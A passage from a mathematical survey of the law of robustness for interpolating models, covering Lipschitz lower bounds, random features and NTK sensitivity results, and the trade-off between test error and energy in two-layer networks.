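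(1/n) Σ_i ξ_i f(x_i) ≥ η/2.

(Bubeck and Sellke prove it with η/4, which leaves room for random fluctuations.) The model's predictions must therefore correlate with the noise.

A function fixed before the data arrive will almost never reach a correlation of η/2 with the label noise, and a flatter function is even less likely to. In high dimension, a function with Lipschitz constant L on the unit sphere is nearly constant, since at a typical input it differs from its mean by only about L/√d. The constant part contributes almost nothing to the correlation. The rest is an average of n independent products, each of typical size at most τL/√d, so its standard deviation is about τL/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches η/2 is at most about exp(−c·η²nd/(τ²L²)) for some constant c.

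The learner, of course, chooses f after seeing the labels. If there are M candidate functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most M times the probability for a single one. A fit is then unlikely unless log M is at least of order η²nd/(τ²L²), which rearranges to

L ≳ (η/τ) √(nd/log M).

A model with p real parameters has infinitely many candidates, but a fine grid of parameter values comes close to all of them. If the parameters are bounded and a small change in them changes the function only slightly, log M for the grid is about p times a logarithmic factor. Up to logarithms, this gives the universal law of robustness:

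Lip(f) ≳ (η/τ) √(nd/p).

With n = 10,000 examples in d = 100 dimensions, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and falls to order 1 only at a million parameters. In general, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires about nd parameters, d times as many as the n that usually suffice for an exact fit.

### What the universal law assumes

The theorem assumes that Lipschitz functions of the inputs are nearly constant, a property known as isoperimetry. The probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c doesn't grow with d. Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate satisfy this condition, as do inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere or a suitably scaled hypercube. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions,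 provided the number of components is small compared with nη².

The bound on the weights matters less in practice because their size enters only through the logarithm. But some bound is necessary, since a single real number of unlimited size can encode arbitrarily many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a specially designed activation function and one adjustable parameter that can be as large as 2^(2^d). Given up to 2^d/100 random labels, the network can fit at least three quarters of them with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) at most. From the parameter count alone, one would expect the constant to be exponentially large.

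Where the law applies, its rate is close to the best possible. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about √2 apart, so one can center a smooth bump on each training input that equals y_i there and vanishes at distance 1. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order one and takes n(d + 1) parameters to specify. With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto about p/n dimensions. This brings the training points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p).

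### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. They considered random ±1 labels on inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere. A two-layer network with N neurons has about Nd parameters, so √(nd/p) becomes √(n/N), and the conjecture is that every such network that fits the data satisfies

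Lip(f) ≥ c√(n/N),

for any Lipschitz activation and weights of any size. About n/d neurons can fit the labels, but a fit with a Lipschitz constant of order one would need about n, or one neuron per training example.

Bubeck and colleagues proved special cases, including sample sizes close to the input dimension, and tested the remaining cases experimentally. They trained ReLU networks on 10,000 random labels, varied d from 10 to 5,000, and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 random inputs. This gradient stayed roughly constant when N = n and grew in proportion to √d when N = 10n/d. The measurement understates the Lipschitz constant, because a network may be steeper at inputs the sample missed. Husain and Balle then proved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021). The universal law also covers these networks.

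In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removed the bound on the weights for every continuous piecewise-linear activation. For ReLU networks the theorem gives

Lip(f) ≥ c·η √(n/((N + 1) log(C(N + 1)nd/η))),

which is the conjectured rate up to one logarithmic factor. The proof counts functions rather than weights. A two-layer ReLU network is linear except along flat creases, at most one per neuron. Where only one crease passes, crossing it changes the slope by exactly that neuron's coefficient (once the neuron's weight vector has been scaled to length 1), and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L. However large the original weights were, the same function therefore has a description with bounded coefficients, and the counting argument can use that description. The sphere needs a small correction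 and at least three dimensions. A second version of the theorem replaces N by the number of distinct creases, so adding redundant neurons doesn't weaken the bound.

This argument fails for smooth activations. Two nearly identical smooth neurons with huge opposite weights can almost cancel, so a network can have a small Lipschitz constant even when its weights are huge. For general Lipschitz activations, Shmalo has results only for networks of up to three neurons. The conjecture without the logarithm remains open even for ReLU.

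### Other data distributions

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption, and the factor d in the law depends on it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of order √(n/p) for models with bounded weights and arbitrary inputs in a bounded region. It concludes that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. It also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters but barely constrains the function in high dimension. For a million examples in 100 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.15.

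*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the law's assumptions one at a time. For mixtures of unlike components, the bound uses the average of their isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one, provided the labels depend on the component only through the input. For models with several outputs, the bound keeps its rate if one sums the squared Lipschitz constants of the outputs. The other two extensions cover log-concave inputs, whose tails can be heavier than a Gaussian's, and inputs that form a Markov chain, where each depends on the one before. Both keep the rate √(nd/p), with an extra logarithm of d in the log-concave case.

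These last two results apply only to models of limited size. The log-concave theorem requires p times a logarithm to be at most 61n, and the logarithm is at least log 48 ≈ 3.9, so the theorem covers at most about 16 parameters per training example. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. The theorem therefore does not cover models with close to nd parameters, the range that made the original law striking. For those models, the relevant result is still Bubeck and Sellke's remark that, under a related condition on the inputs, the bound weakens to n√d/p, which requires n√d parameters rather than nd. The Markov theorem is narrower still, because its constants, which Peter did not try to optimize, restrict it to fewer than one parameter per 10,000 examples.

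### Dohmatob's bounds on the average slope

The universal law concerns a model's steepest slope and can't be extended to the average slope of every model. The sum of bumps is a counterexample, because a fresh input is about √2 away from every training point, and the function is flat at that distance. Bubeck and Sellke note that the mean squared gradient of an interpolating function can even be exponentially small.

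Dohmatob obtains bounds on the Sobolev seminorm S(f) by considering only functions of the form

f(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x_i, x),

where K is the kernel of the model and the x_i are the training inputs. This class contains the minimum-norm interpolator and every ridge regression fit with that kernel, but not functions built by hand from other ingredients.

For infinitely wide models, the proof first shows that fitting noise takes a large norm. By a standard generalization bound, functions with kernel norm at most r can push the training error below the noise level by at most about r/√n. A large norm does not by itself imply a steep function, however. The Poincaré inequality on the unit sphere supplies part of the connection, because it makes S(f)² at least about d times the variance of f over fresh inputs. Random matrix theory then shows that d times this variance is at least a constant times ‖f‖²,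 provided n/d stays below a constant less than 1 and the kernel φ(x·x′) has a nonzero slope φ′(0). Combining these gives

S(f) ≳ (τ² − training error) · √n,

up to logarithms, with probability tending to one.

The same form of bound holds in the other cases, with the factors in the table in place of √n. The last column shows whether Dohmatob also proves a matching upper bound for the minimum-norm interpolator.

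| Model | Sizes assumed | Factor, inputs of length 1 | Factor, inputs of length √d | Matching upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, infinite width | n/d below a constant less than 1 | √n | √(n/d) | Yes, for ReLU |
| NTK, infinite width | n/d below a constant less than 1 | √n | √(n/d) | No |
| Random features, width N | N proportional to d | √n | √(n/d) | Yes, if n is also proportional to d and n ≠ N |
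| NTK, width N | N proportional to d and at most of order n | √(n/N) | √(n/(Nd)) | No |

For the infinitely wide ReLU random features model, the interpolator's Lipschitz constant is at most of order √n, so its steepest slope is comparable to its average slope. At finite width, the interpolator's seminorm is of order √n throughout the proportional limit, except at n = N, where its ratio to √n diverges. A fixed ridge penalty removes the divergence, but the seminorm is still of order √n.

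The abstract describes all the bounds as tight, but for the NTK the main theorems prove only lower bounds. The finite-width NTK bound may be quite loose. When n, d and N are all proportional, it is only a constant, whereas the bound for an infinitely wide NTK with slightly fewer examples than dimensions is √n. In the experiments, the seminorm did grow roughly linearly with √(n/N) away from certain peaks.

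Width doesn't appear in the bounds for random features. A random features model trains N parameters, so the universal law gives a bound of √(nd/N), which drops to order one when N reaches nd. The infinitely wide model still has a seminorm of order √n. Extra parameters can make a smooth fit possible without making the trained model smooth, and Bombari and colleagues' sharper results for minimum-norm interpolators show that whether this happens depends on the architecture.

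The condition φ′(0) ≠ 0 is essential, because without it kernel regression can fit noise without a large average slope. The condition fails for the absolute-value activation, whose random features kernel is approximately 2/π + t²/π for a small inner product t. In Dohmatob's experiment with d = 500 and infinite width, the seminorm for this activation stayed flat as n rose from 100 to 1,000, while for ReLU it grew like √n. Because the absolute-value kernel has no linear term, it fits the noise mainly through narrow bumps around the training inputs, and the slope at a fresh input is only of order √(n/d).

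### Multiple descent in robustness

In Dohmatob's experiments, the seminorm also rose sharply at certain sample sizes and then fell again, and the test error peaked at the same sizes. Dohmatob calls this multiple descent in robustness. The width here is fixed and n varies, unlike in the double descent curves of Mei and Montanari.

For the NTK, Dohmatob used d = 50 and N = 40, which gives Nd = 2,000 parameters. The seminorm of the unpenalized fit spiked at n = 2,000 for all four activations (ReLU, tanh, absolute value and the Gaussian error function), and tanh and the error function had a second spike at n = N = 40. For random features with d = 300 and N = 600, the paper reports a spike at n = d for all four activations and another at n = N for tanh and the error function. More label noise made the spikes higher, and ridge penalties between 0.00001 and 0.001 reduced them.

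Only the random features peak at n = N has been proved. There the seminorm is proportional to the length of the output weight vector, which Mei and Montanari had already shown to diverge. Near the threshold the kernel matrix is almost singular, so fitting some components of the noise requires very large weights. The theorem also covers ReLU and the absolute value, so it is odd that the paper reports this peak for only two of the activations. Dohmatob suggests that near-singular kernel matrices also cause the other peaks, but leaves the proof to future work.

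### What √n means for inputs of length √d

For inputs of length √d, Dohmatob's √n becomes √(n/d), which is less than 1 when there are fewer examples than dimensions, but the sensitivity is still of order √n.

This resolves an apparent conflict with the exact formulas for ridge regression, in which the interpolator's weights have a finite length in the proportional limit. Take d = 2n and τ² = 0.5. On inputs of length √d, the noise contributes a component of length √(τ²n/(d − n)) ≈ 0.71 to the linear interpolator's weights, for any d. On inputs of length 1, the same component has length 0.71√d, or √n. For a 784-pixel image scaled to length √784 = 28, an attack of radius 0.5 along this component moves the output by about 0.35, and an attack of 10 percent of the input's length moves it by about 2. If d grows with d/n fixed, the effect of the fixed-radius attack stays the same while the effect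 of the 10 percent attack grows like √d, so whether fitting noise makes the model "increasingly fragile" depends on how the attack's radius scales with the input's length.

The universal law changes in the same way, becoming Lip(f) ≳ (η/τ)√(n/p) for inputs of length √d. A Lipschitz constant of order one then requires only about n parameters, roughly as many as an exact fit requires anyway. Robustness to attacks whose size is a fixed fraction of the input's length requires d times more.

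Under that stricter criterion, a robust model must be nearly constant if the data come from a single isoperimetric distribution, as it must on Gaussian inputs. Like the sum of bumps, it can memorize every training label and still predict almost the same value everywhere else. Mixtures are more promising for real classification because a smooth function can take a different, nearly constant value on each well-separated component.

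### From the bounds to practice

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks of various sizes to resist attacks on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 to 90 percent at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95 percent at 3 million. With d = 784 pixels, nd is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke instead use an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150, reasoning that real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which gives a range of 1 to 10 million parameters. By similar reasoning, they suggest that robust models for the much larger ImageNet dataset may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained robustly at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

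They call this comparison highly speculative, and it is weak evidence for the law. The effective dimension is uncertain by a factor of ten. MNIST has little label noise in the usual sense, so they count the few percent of difficult images as noise. Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on test images attacked with a bounded change to each pixel, whereas the law relates training error to the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. The law's constants also make numerical predictions difficult. In Peter's explicit version for Gaussian inputs, the lower bound for a model with one parameter per example exceeds 1 only if d is above about a million. Smaller constants may be provable, but for now the law describes how the required steepness scales and doesn't predict its size for a given network.

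The law implies that a smooth model that fits the noise must have many parameters. It doesn't imply that a model with many parameters will be smooth, or that fitting the noise is beneficial. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level avoids the law's conclusion, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarially trained networks. Wu and colleagues suggest that reducing the training set may help robustness when the set is large relative to the dimension, but this follows from the bound only if the model must fit the noise in every example it receives.

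Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization, meaning how well a model's error under attack on the training set carries over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this question. Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant L and a clean training error of at most τ² − η. An attack of radius ε can raise its training error to at most (√(τ² − η) + Lε)², while its test error on noisy labels is at least τ² even without an attack. The attacked test error therefore exceeds the attacked training error by at least

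τ² − (√(τ² − η) + Lε)².

This is positive only if Lε < τ − √(τ² − η). For τ² = 0.5, that means Lε < 0.71 for an exact fit and Lε < 0.21 for a fit that halves the noise, so the result guarantees a gap only for fairly smooth models or weak attacks. For a smooth model that has memorized noise, training error understates test error, but this gap comes entirely from label noise in the test set. It doesn't show that the attack itself does more damage on new data.

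From this gap, More and colleagues derive lower bounds on L. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d) whatever the attack radius, matching the result of Wu and colleagues. For functions with small robust loss, the bound weakens as the radius grows. It also requires n^(−1/d) to be small compared with η. Even if the unspecified constant in this condition were 1, a margin of η = 0.5 in 784 dimensions would require more than 4^784 examples. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so the link between model size and robust generalization remains open.

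## When extra width makes an interpolating model robust

By the universal law, a smooth fit to noisy labels needs about nd parameters. Bombari and colleagues study when that many parameters are also enough for the minimum-norm interpolator to be robust. With random features and most common activations, this interpolator is not robust at any width. An NTK model with an even activation (σ(−t) = σ(t)) can be robust with well over nd parameters.

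The attack perturbs a fresh test input z, which has length √d, by a fixed fraction of that length. A model is therefore robust here if its sensitivity, ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖, stays bounded as the problem grows. If the labels are of order one and the sensitivity is 20, an attack of 5 percent of the input's length can move the output by 1.

### How label noise enters the gradient

Write F for the n-by-N matrix whose i-th row holds the features σ(w_j·x_i) of the i-th training input. Let J(z) be the d-by-N matrix with columns σ′(w_j·z)w_j. The first-layer weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, which keeps each w_j·x of order one. The interpolator has output weights θ = Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹y, so its gradient at z is

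∇f(z) = J(z)θ = A(z)y, with A(z) = J(z)Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix A(z) depends on the inputs and the random weights but not on the labels. The noise ξ in the labels therefore adds a vector A(z)ξ to the gradient, with mean squared length τ²‖A(z)‖_F². Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The target function adds a vector of its own, but the noise is independent of it, so the two are very unlikely to cancel. With high probability,

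sensitivity ≥ (τ/2)·√d·‖A(z)‖_F.

The labels have now dropped out, and only the size of A(z) remains to be found.

### The interaction matrix

Bombari and colleagues split A(z) into a part that contains the test input and a part that doesn't. Let F̃ be the feature matrix after subtracting each feature's average over the input distribution. Then, up to a small error,

A(z) ≈ M(z)(F̃F̃ᵀ)⁻¹, with M(z) = J(z)F̃ᵀ.

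They call M(z) the interaction matrix. Its i-th column is the gradient, with respect to z, of the feature similarity between z and the i-th training input.

Much of the proof justifies subtracting the average of the features. ReLU-like features have a positive average, which gives FFᵀ one very large eigenvalue, of order nN. A bound that divided by this eigenvalue would guarantee a sensitivity of only about 1/√n, which is too weak to be useful. Removing the average changes ‖A(z)‖_F by at most the order of √(n + d)/d, which is small enough for the proof to work.

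The size of M(z) follows from a short calculation. Its i-th column is

Σ_j σ′(w_j·z) σ̃(w_j·x_i) w_j,

where σ̃ is the centered feature. Two independent inputs are almost orthogonal in high dimension, so w_j·z and w_j·x_i behave like independent standard Gaussian variables. The weight vector w_j is slightly correlated with both. Its correlation with w_j·x_i contributes, on average, m²x_i/d per neuron, where

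m = E[σ′(ρ)], with ρ standard Gaussian,

is the mean slope of the activation. Its correlation with w_j·z contributes almost nothing, because the centered feature averages zero. Summed over N neurons, the column is close to (N/d)m²x_i, which has length m²N/√d. With n such columns,

‖M(z)‖_F ≈ m²N√(n/d).

The mean slope m is 1/2 for ReLU and zero for any even activation, because an even function's slopes on the two sides of the origin cancel. Since m² is also the slope φ′(0) of the infinitely wide random features kernel, requiring m to be nonzero is the same condition that Dohmatob needed for a lower bound on the average slope.

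### Why the width cancels

The largest eigenvalue of F̃F̃ᵀ is at most of order N(n + d)/d. When n is at least d, this is of order Nn/d, and dividing the interaction matrix by it gives

‖A(z)‖_F ≳ m²N√(n/d) / (Nn/d) = m²√(d/n).

Multiplying by τ√d gives a sensitivity of at least order τd/√n. This bound does not depend on the width N, because extra neurons enlarge the interaction matrix and the kernel matrix by the same factor.

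The theorem assumes that n is smaller than d^(3/2) by more than a few logarithms. Then d exceeds n^(2/3), so

d/√n > n^(2/3 − 1/2) = n^(1/6),

which is the bound that Bombari and colleagues state. It is the worst case over the allowed range, and the sensitivity need not grow like n^(1/6) as data are added. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, d/√n falls from 32 at n = 1,000 to 5.6 at n ≈ 32,000, where it meets n^(1/6). When n is below d, the largest eigenvalue is only of order N, and the same steps give √n, which is Dohmatob's rate.

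Ordinary linear regression explains the expression d/√n. With many more examples than dimensions, least squares estimates each of d coefficients with an error variance of about τ²/n. The errors together form a vector of length τ√(d/n), and multiplying by the input length √d gives τd/√n. In this range of sample sizes, the random features model is roughly as sensitive to label noise as a linear model, however many neurons it has. The ReLU kernel interpolator with d = 2n and τ² = 0.5 is an example at infinite width. Noise adds a component of length 0.37 to its fitted weights, and hence about 12 to its sensitivity when d = 1,000. (ReLU is not smooth enough for the theorem, but the exact ridge formulas cover its kernel.)

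Dohmatob's bounds cover only widths proportional to d and, for n below d, infinite width. Bombari and colleagues cover the widths in between and sample sizes up to nearly d^(3/2).

When n is well above d, the noise contributes less sensitivity than a unit-length linear target, whose sensitivity is √d. Under an attack of fixed radius ε, the noise component changes the output by only about ετ√(d/n), which shrinks as n grows.

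### The NTK with an even activation

For the NTK, Bombari and colleagues start from a network with two groups of N neurons. The groups share the same initial weights but enter the output with opposite signs, so the initial output is zero. The model has p = 2Nd parameters. Its activation must be even, with a Lipschitz derivative, and N can be at most of order d. To guarantee an exact fit, Nd must exceed n by several logarithmic factors. The result is an upper bound that holds for any labels of order one, with or without noise.

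The proof multiplies four sizes: the input length, the largest singular value of the interaction matrix, the largest eigenvalue of the inverse kernel matrix, and the length of the label vector. Up to constants, the product is

√d · (√N + √n)√d·log N · 1/(Nd) · √n = log N · (1 + √(n/N)) · √(n/N).

If N is at least of order n, the bracket is bounded and the sensitivity is at most of order

log N · √(n/N), or equivalently log N · √(nd/p).

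This is the rate of the universal law, apart from the logarithm. The sensitivity stays bounded once N is at least about n log² N.

The even activation matters because the interaction matrix contains the sums

Σ_j σ′(w_j·x_i) σ′(w_j·z).

The derivative of an even function is odd, so for nearly orthogonal inputs the terms are as often negative as positive, and the sum is of order √N. If the mean slope m were nonzero, the sum would be close to m²N, and for n below d the same estimate would give √n at any width. This agrees with Dohmatob's lower bound for infinitely wide NTK models. That bound doesn't apply to even activations because their kernel has zero slope at the origin.

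The robust case covers a narrow range of sample sizes, with far fewer examples than dimensions, because N must be well above n but can't grow faster than d. The logarithm also matters at realistic sizes. With N = d = 10,000, the factor log N·√(n/N) is 0.9 for n = 100 and 2.9 for n = 1,000.

An even activation also restricts what the model can learn. The NTK features are σ′(w_j·x)x, and changing the sign of x changes the sign of both factors, so f(−x) = f(x). When inputs are symmetric around zero, such a function has no correlation with a linear target, so its test error is at least that of predicting zero. Even targets are also hard to learn in this regime, because a quadratic component alone takes on the order of d² examples when inputs are uniformly spread. The robust interpolator then fits each training label through a narrow bump and predicts nearly the same value everywhere else. This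 shows that a model can memorize its training data and still have low sensitivity, but the theorem doesn't show that a robust model can predict well.

### Architecture or activation

The random features theorem requires an activation with a nonzero mean slope, while the NTK theorem requires a mean slope of zero. Because the theorems differ in activation as well as architecture, they don't establish that NTK models benefit from width and random features models don't.

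A rough count suggests that an even activation would help random features too. The N terms in each column of M(z) would have no systematic part, so they would add up like random steps, to a length of about √N instead of N/√d. The noise would then contribute about √(nd/N) to the sensitivity, which is again the universal law's rate, since this model has N parameters. This contribution would level off near √(n/d), the value that Dohmatob's experiment with the absolute-value activation suggests at infinite width. Bombari and colleagues show only that M(z) is of smaller order when the mean slope is zero, and don't prove these estimates.

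The activation also helps reconcile the NTK theorem with Hao and Zhang's result that the adversarial risk of lazily trained networks diverges. Their networks use ReLU, which has a mean slope of 1/2, and are wider than d², far beyond the widths in the NTK theorem.

### Simulations

Bombari and colleagues tested the predictions on Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000 and n = 400, 800 and 1,600, averaging over 10 trials. They compared tanh, which has a nonzero mean slope, with x², which is even. For random features, the sensitivity with tanh appeared to level off as the width grew, while with x² it was much lower and kept falling. The NTK model showed the same contrast, and its sensitivity with tanh leveled off at about ten times the value with x². Runs with the cosine, which is even, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, showed the same pattern. (The paper gives the formula of the logistic function for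 softplus, but neither function is even.) The difference also appeared on two standard image datasets, though it was weaker for the NTK model.

The pattern is the same in both architectures, which supports the view that the activation decides whether width helps. The runs also include cases outside the theorems: x² grows too fast for the random features theorem, though the NTK theorem allows it, and no theorem in the paper covers the NTK with tanh. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry may be fundamental to robustness. The logarithmic factors in the assumptions are also large at these sizes. For n = 1,600, n log³ n is about 640,000, whereas d^(3/2) is about 32,000. The simulations are evidence that the behavior appears well before the asymptotic conditions hold.

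### The companion conjecture

Bubeck and colleagues conjectured a lower bound of order √(n/N) on the Lipschitz constant, and also conjectured that it can be attained. For any N between about n/d and n, with n at most polynomial in d, some activation should allow a two-layer network with N neurons to fit the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most order √(n/N) on inputs of length 1. Together, the two conjectures would determine, up to constant factors, how many neurons a two-layer network needs to fit the data with a given Lipschitz constant.

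They proved the converse at the upper end, N = n, with a sum of bumps that uses one ReLU neuron per training input:

f(x) = Σ_i 10 y_i ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9).

In high dimension the bumps don't overlap on the unit sphere, so f fits every label and its slope never exceeds 10. Near the lower end of the width range, polynomial networks fit the labels approximately when n is close to an even power of d. At intermediate widths, each neuron can fit a group of n/N examples with the same label, which gives a Lipschitz constant of order (n/N)·log d instead of √(n/N).

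Bombari and colleagues say that their NTK theorem proves the converse conjecture for a slightly different measure of sensitivity, but it does so for only part of the conjectured range. Their bound has the rate √(n/N) only when N is at least of order n, where the sum of bumps already works. For smaller N the rate becomes (n/N)·log N, much like the earlier construction. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and N = 100, the conjecture allows a Lipschitz constant of order 10, while n/N is 100 even before the logarithm. In July 2026, Shmalo still listed widths well below n as open. Shmalo also gives a ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits arbitrary labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5, provided the training inputs lie on the unit sphere and no two have an inner product above 1/8 in absolute value.

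The difference between the measures also matters more than "slightly different" suggests. The NTK theorem bounds the gradient at a typical fresh input, and this bound tends to zero when N exceeds n by more than log² N. The Lipschitz constant of an interpolator can't tend to zero, because the function has to change by 2 between two training inputs with labels +1 and −1.

The NTK theorem describes the solution that gradient descent finds, whereas the earlier constructions show only that suitable weights exist. Bombari and colleagues extend the theorem to the two-layer network itself, using lazy training with a suitably rescaled initialization.

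### Remaining restrictions and later work

The assumptions of the two theorems barely overlap.

| | Random features | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | N | 2Nd |
| Activation | Smooth, with nonzero mean slope | Even, with Lipschitz derivative |
| Width | Well above both n and d | At most of order d, with Nd well above n |
| Sample size | Well below d^(3/2) | Limited only through the width |
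| Labels | Must contain noise | Any labels of order one |
| Sensitivity at a fresh input | At least of order n^(1/6) | At most of order log N·√(n/N), if N is at least of order n |

Both theorems also assume isoperimetry and centered inputs of length √d, and both describe models fitted without a penalty, starting from an output of zero. Bombari and colleagues call the restriction N = O(d) purely technical. They regard the condition on n in the random features theorem as crucial to their proof and leave open whether it can be relaxed.

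Later work does not appear to have removed these restrictions for adversarial robustness. Hou and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the robustness of overfitted NTK models under standard training "remains largely unexplored". Researchers have mainly made progress on related quantities.

Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, study how much a training example influences predictions on inputs that share only an irrelevant part of it, such as the background of an image. They define a feature alignment between a test input and a training input, after removing the directions that the other training examples span. Adding a training example changes the prediction at the test input by the alignment times the change in the prediction at that example. The alignment uses feature similarities, whereas the interaction matrix contains their gradients.

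For this quantity, they drop several conditions. Their random features theorem allows ReLU and sample sizes up to nearly d², and their NTK theorem requires neither an even activation nor a zero initial output, though it keeps N = O(d) and requires n > d. The alignment also depends on the activation. Suppose the shared part makes up half of the input's coordinates. If the activation's derivative is a constant plus a linear term, the NTK alignment is 0.5² = 0.25. If a seventh-degree Hermite polynomial replaces the linear term, the alignment falls to 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. But replacing half of an input is not a small worst-case perturbation, so these results don't extend the robustness theorems.

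*Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) applies a similar analysis to text, where the perturbation replaces one word. The effect on ordinary random features shrinks as the text gets longer, and changing these features significantly requires altering a constant fraction of the words. Random features built from an attention layer, which weights words by their relevance to one another, respond strongly to replacing a single word, however long the text is. The paper treats this sensitivity as an advantage for language tasks, since one word can change the meaning, and it is a defect only when the correct answer should stay the same.

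The threshold of nd parameters also appears in work on privacy. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) show that in a random features model with far more than nd parameters, the span of the training features nearly determines the training inputs. In an experiment with 100 images of 3,072 values each (nd is about 307,000), an optimization method recovered all the images from the trained weights of a model with ten times nd parameters. Iurada and colleagues suggest that data reconstruction and robustness are inherently connected, because nd parameters are necessary for a smooth fit and, in some settings, sufficient. However, their theorem assumes an activation with a nonzero mean slope, and random features with such an activation stay fragile at any width. When the labels are noisy, going far beyond nd parameters can therefore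 make the training data recoverable without making the model robust.

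## Unlimited data: approximation error, sensitivity and initial weights

So far in this report, models have become steep because they had to fit a finite training set, usually one with noisy labels. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) removes this cause by giving the learner unlimited data, so label noise averages out and has no effect on the fitted model. This leaves the effects of the network's width, which weights are trained, and their random initial values.

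### The setting and the two measures

The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, of length about √d, and the labels come from a quadratic target,

f*(x) = xᵀBx − tr(B),

where B is a symmetric d-by-d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace tr(B), the sum of the eigenvalues, makes the target average zero. The width N and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio ρ = N/d. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, had already calculated the test error in this setting, and Dohmatob and Bietti add the robustness.

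The target has variance 2‖B‖², where ‖B‖ is the Frobenius norm. Its gradient is 2Bx, so its Dirichlet energy is 4‖B‖². Dividing by these values gives two normalized measures of a model f:

- the normalized test error e = E(f − f*)² / (2‖B‖²)
- the normalized energy s = E‖∇f‖² / (4‖B‖²)

A model that always predicts zero has e = 1 and s = 0, and a perfect model has e = 0 and s = 1. Dohmatob and Bietti call a model more robust when its energy is lower. The energy describes small attacks of a fixed radius ε on inputs of length √d.

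### Why error and energy add up to one

In several training regimes, Dohmatob and Bietti find that e + s = 1, so the energy can fall only if the test error rises.

With unlimited data, least squares over a linear family of functions projects the target onto that family. The fitted function is then uncorrelated with its error, so by Pythagoras's theorem its mean square is 1 − e times the target's variance. The energy of a quadratic function with mean zero is twice its variance, so if the fitted function is of this kind, its normalized energy is also 1 − e.

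The simplest case is a fully trained network with activation t², output weights fixed at one and a trainable offset. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, using each example once, finds the best approximation of B with at most N nonzero eigenvalues. The network keeps the N largest eigenvalues λ_k of B and drops the rest. Its energy is therefore

s = Σ_{k ≤ N} λ_k² / Σ_k λ_k²,

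and its error is the share that it dropped. Once N reaches d, the network reproduces the target exactly.

An NTK model with the same activation keeps its random weight vectors w_j and can fit only quadratic functions in which at least one factor of each product is some w_j·x. When N is at least d, this covers every quadratic function. When N is smaller, the model misses the part of B that acts entirely within the d − N directions orthogonal to all the weight vectors. For isotropic weights, Ghorbani and colleagues give the average error as

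e = (1 − ρ)²(1 − β) + (1 − ρ)β, with β = tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²).

The number β is 1 when B is a multiple of the identity and close to 0 when a few directions dominate.

The projection argument proves that error and energy sum to one for the NTK for every B, whereas Dohmatob and Bietti state that this holds only when β = 1. Their energy formula gives too low a value when β < 1 and N < d, because their proof uses a solution that is not the least-squares one. That solution captures only half of the part of B that links the weight vectors' span to the orthogonal directions. For ρ = 1/2 and β near 0, their formula gives an energy of 0.375, but the least-squares fit has an energy of 0.75.

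### Alignment between the random weights and the target

A random features model has only N trainable weights, far fewer than the roughly d²/2 entries of B. If its first-layer weights w_j are Gaussian with covariance Γ, scaled so that tr(Γ) = 1, and its activation is σ(t) = t² − 1, the model computes a quadratic form with matrix Σ_j θ_j w_jw_jᵀ. All neurons have nearly the same correlation with the target, so the best output weights θ_j are nearly equal. The matrix is therefore close to cΓ plus random error, where training determines only the scalar c.

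Dohmatob and Bietti measure how well the shape fits by the alignment

α = tr(BΓ)/(‖B‖·‖Γ‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. For this activation, the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues becomes

e = 1 − α²·N‖Γ‖²/(1 + N‖Γ‖²),

and the energy is s = 1 − e. As N/d grows, the error falls to 1 − α² and the energy rises to α². Extra width can't make up for poor alignment. For isotropic weights α² = β, so if a few directions dominate the target, even a very wide model predicts almost zero everywhere.

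In simulations with d = 450, Ghorbani and colleagues drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution, for which β is about 1/2. For this β and quadratic activations, the formulas give the following values.

| Model | Error, N = d/2 | Energy, N = d/2 | Error, N = 2d | Energy, N = 2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| NTK, isotropic weights | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |
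| Random features, Γ proportional to B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
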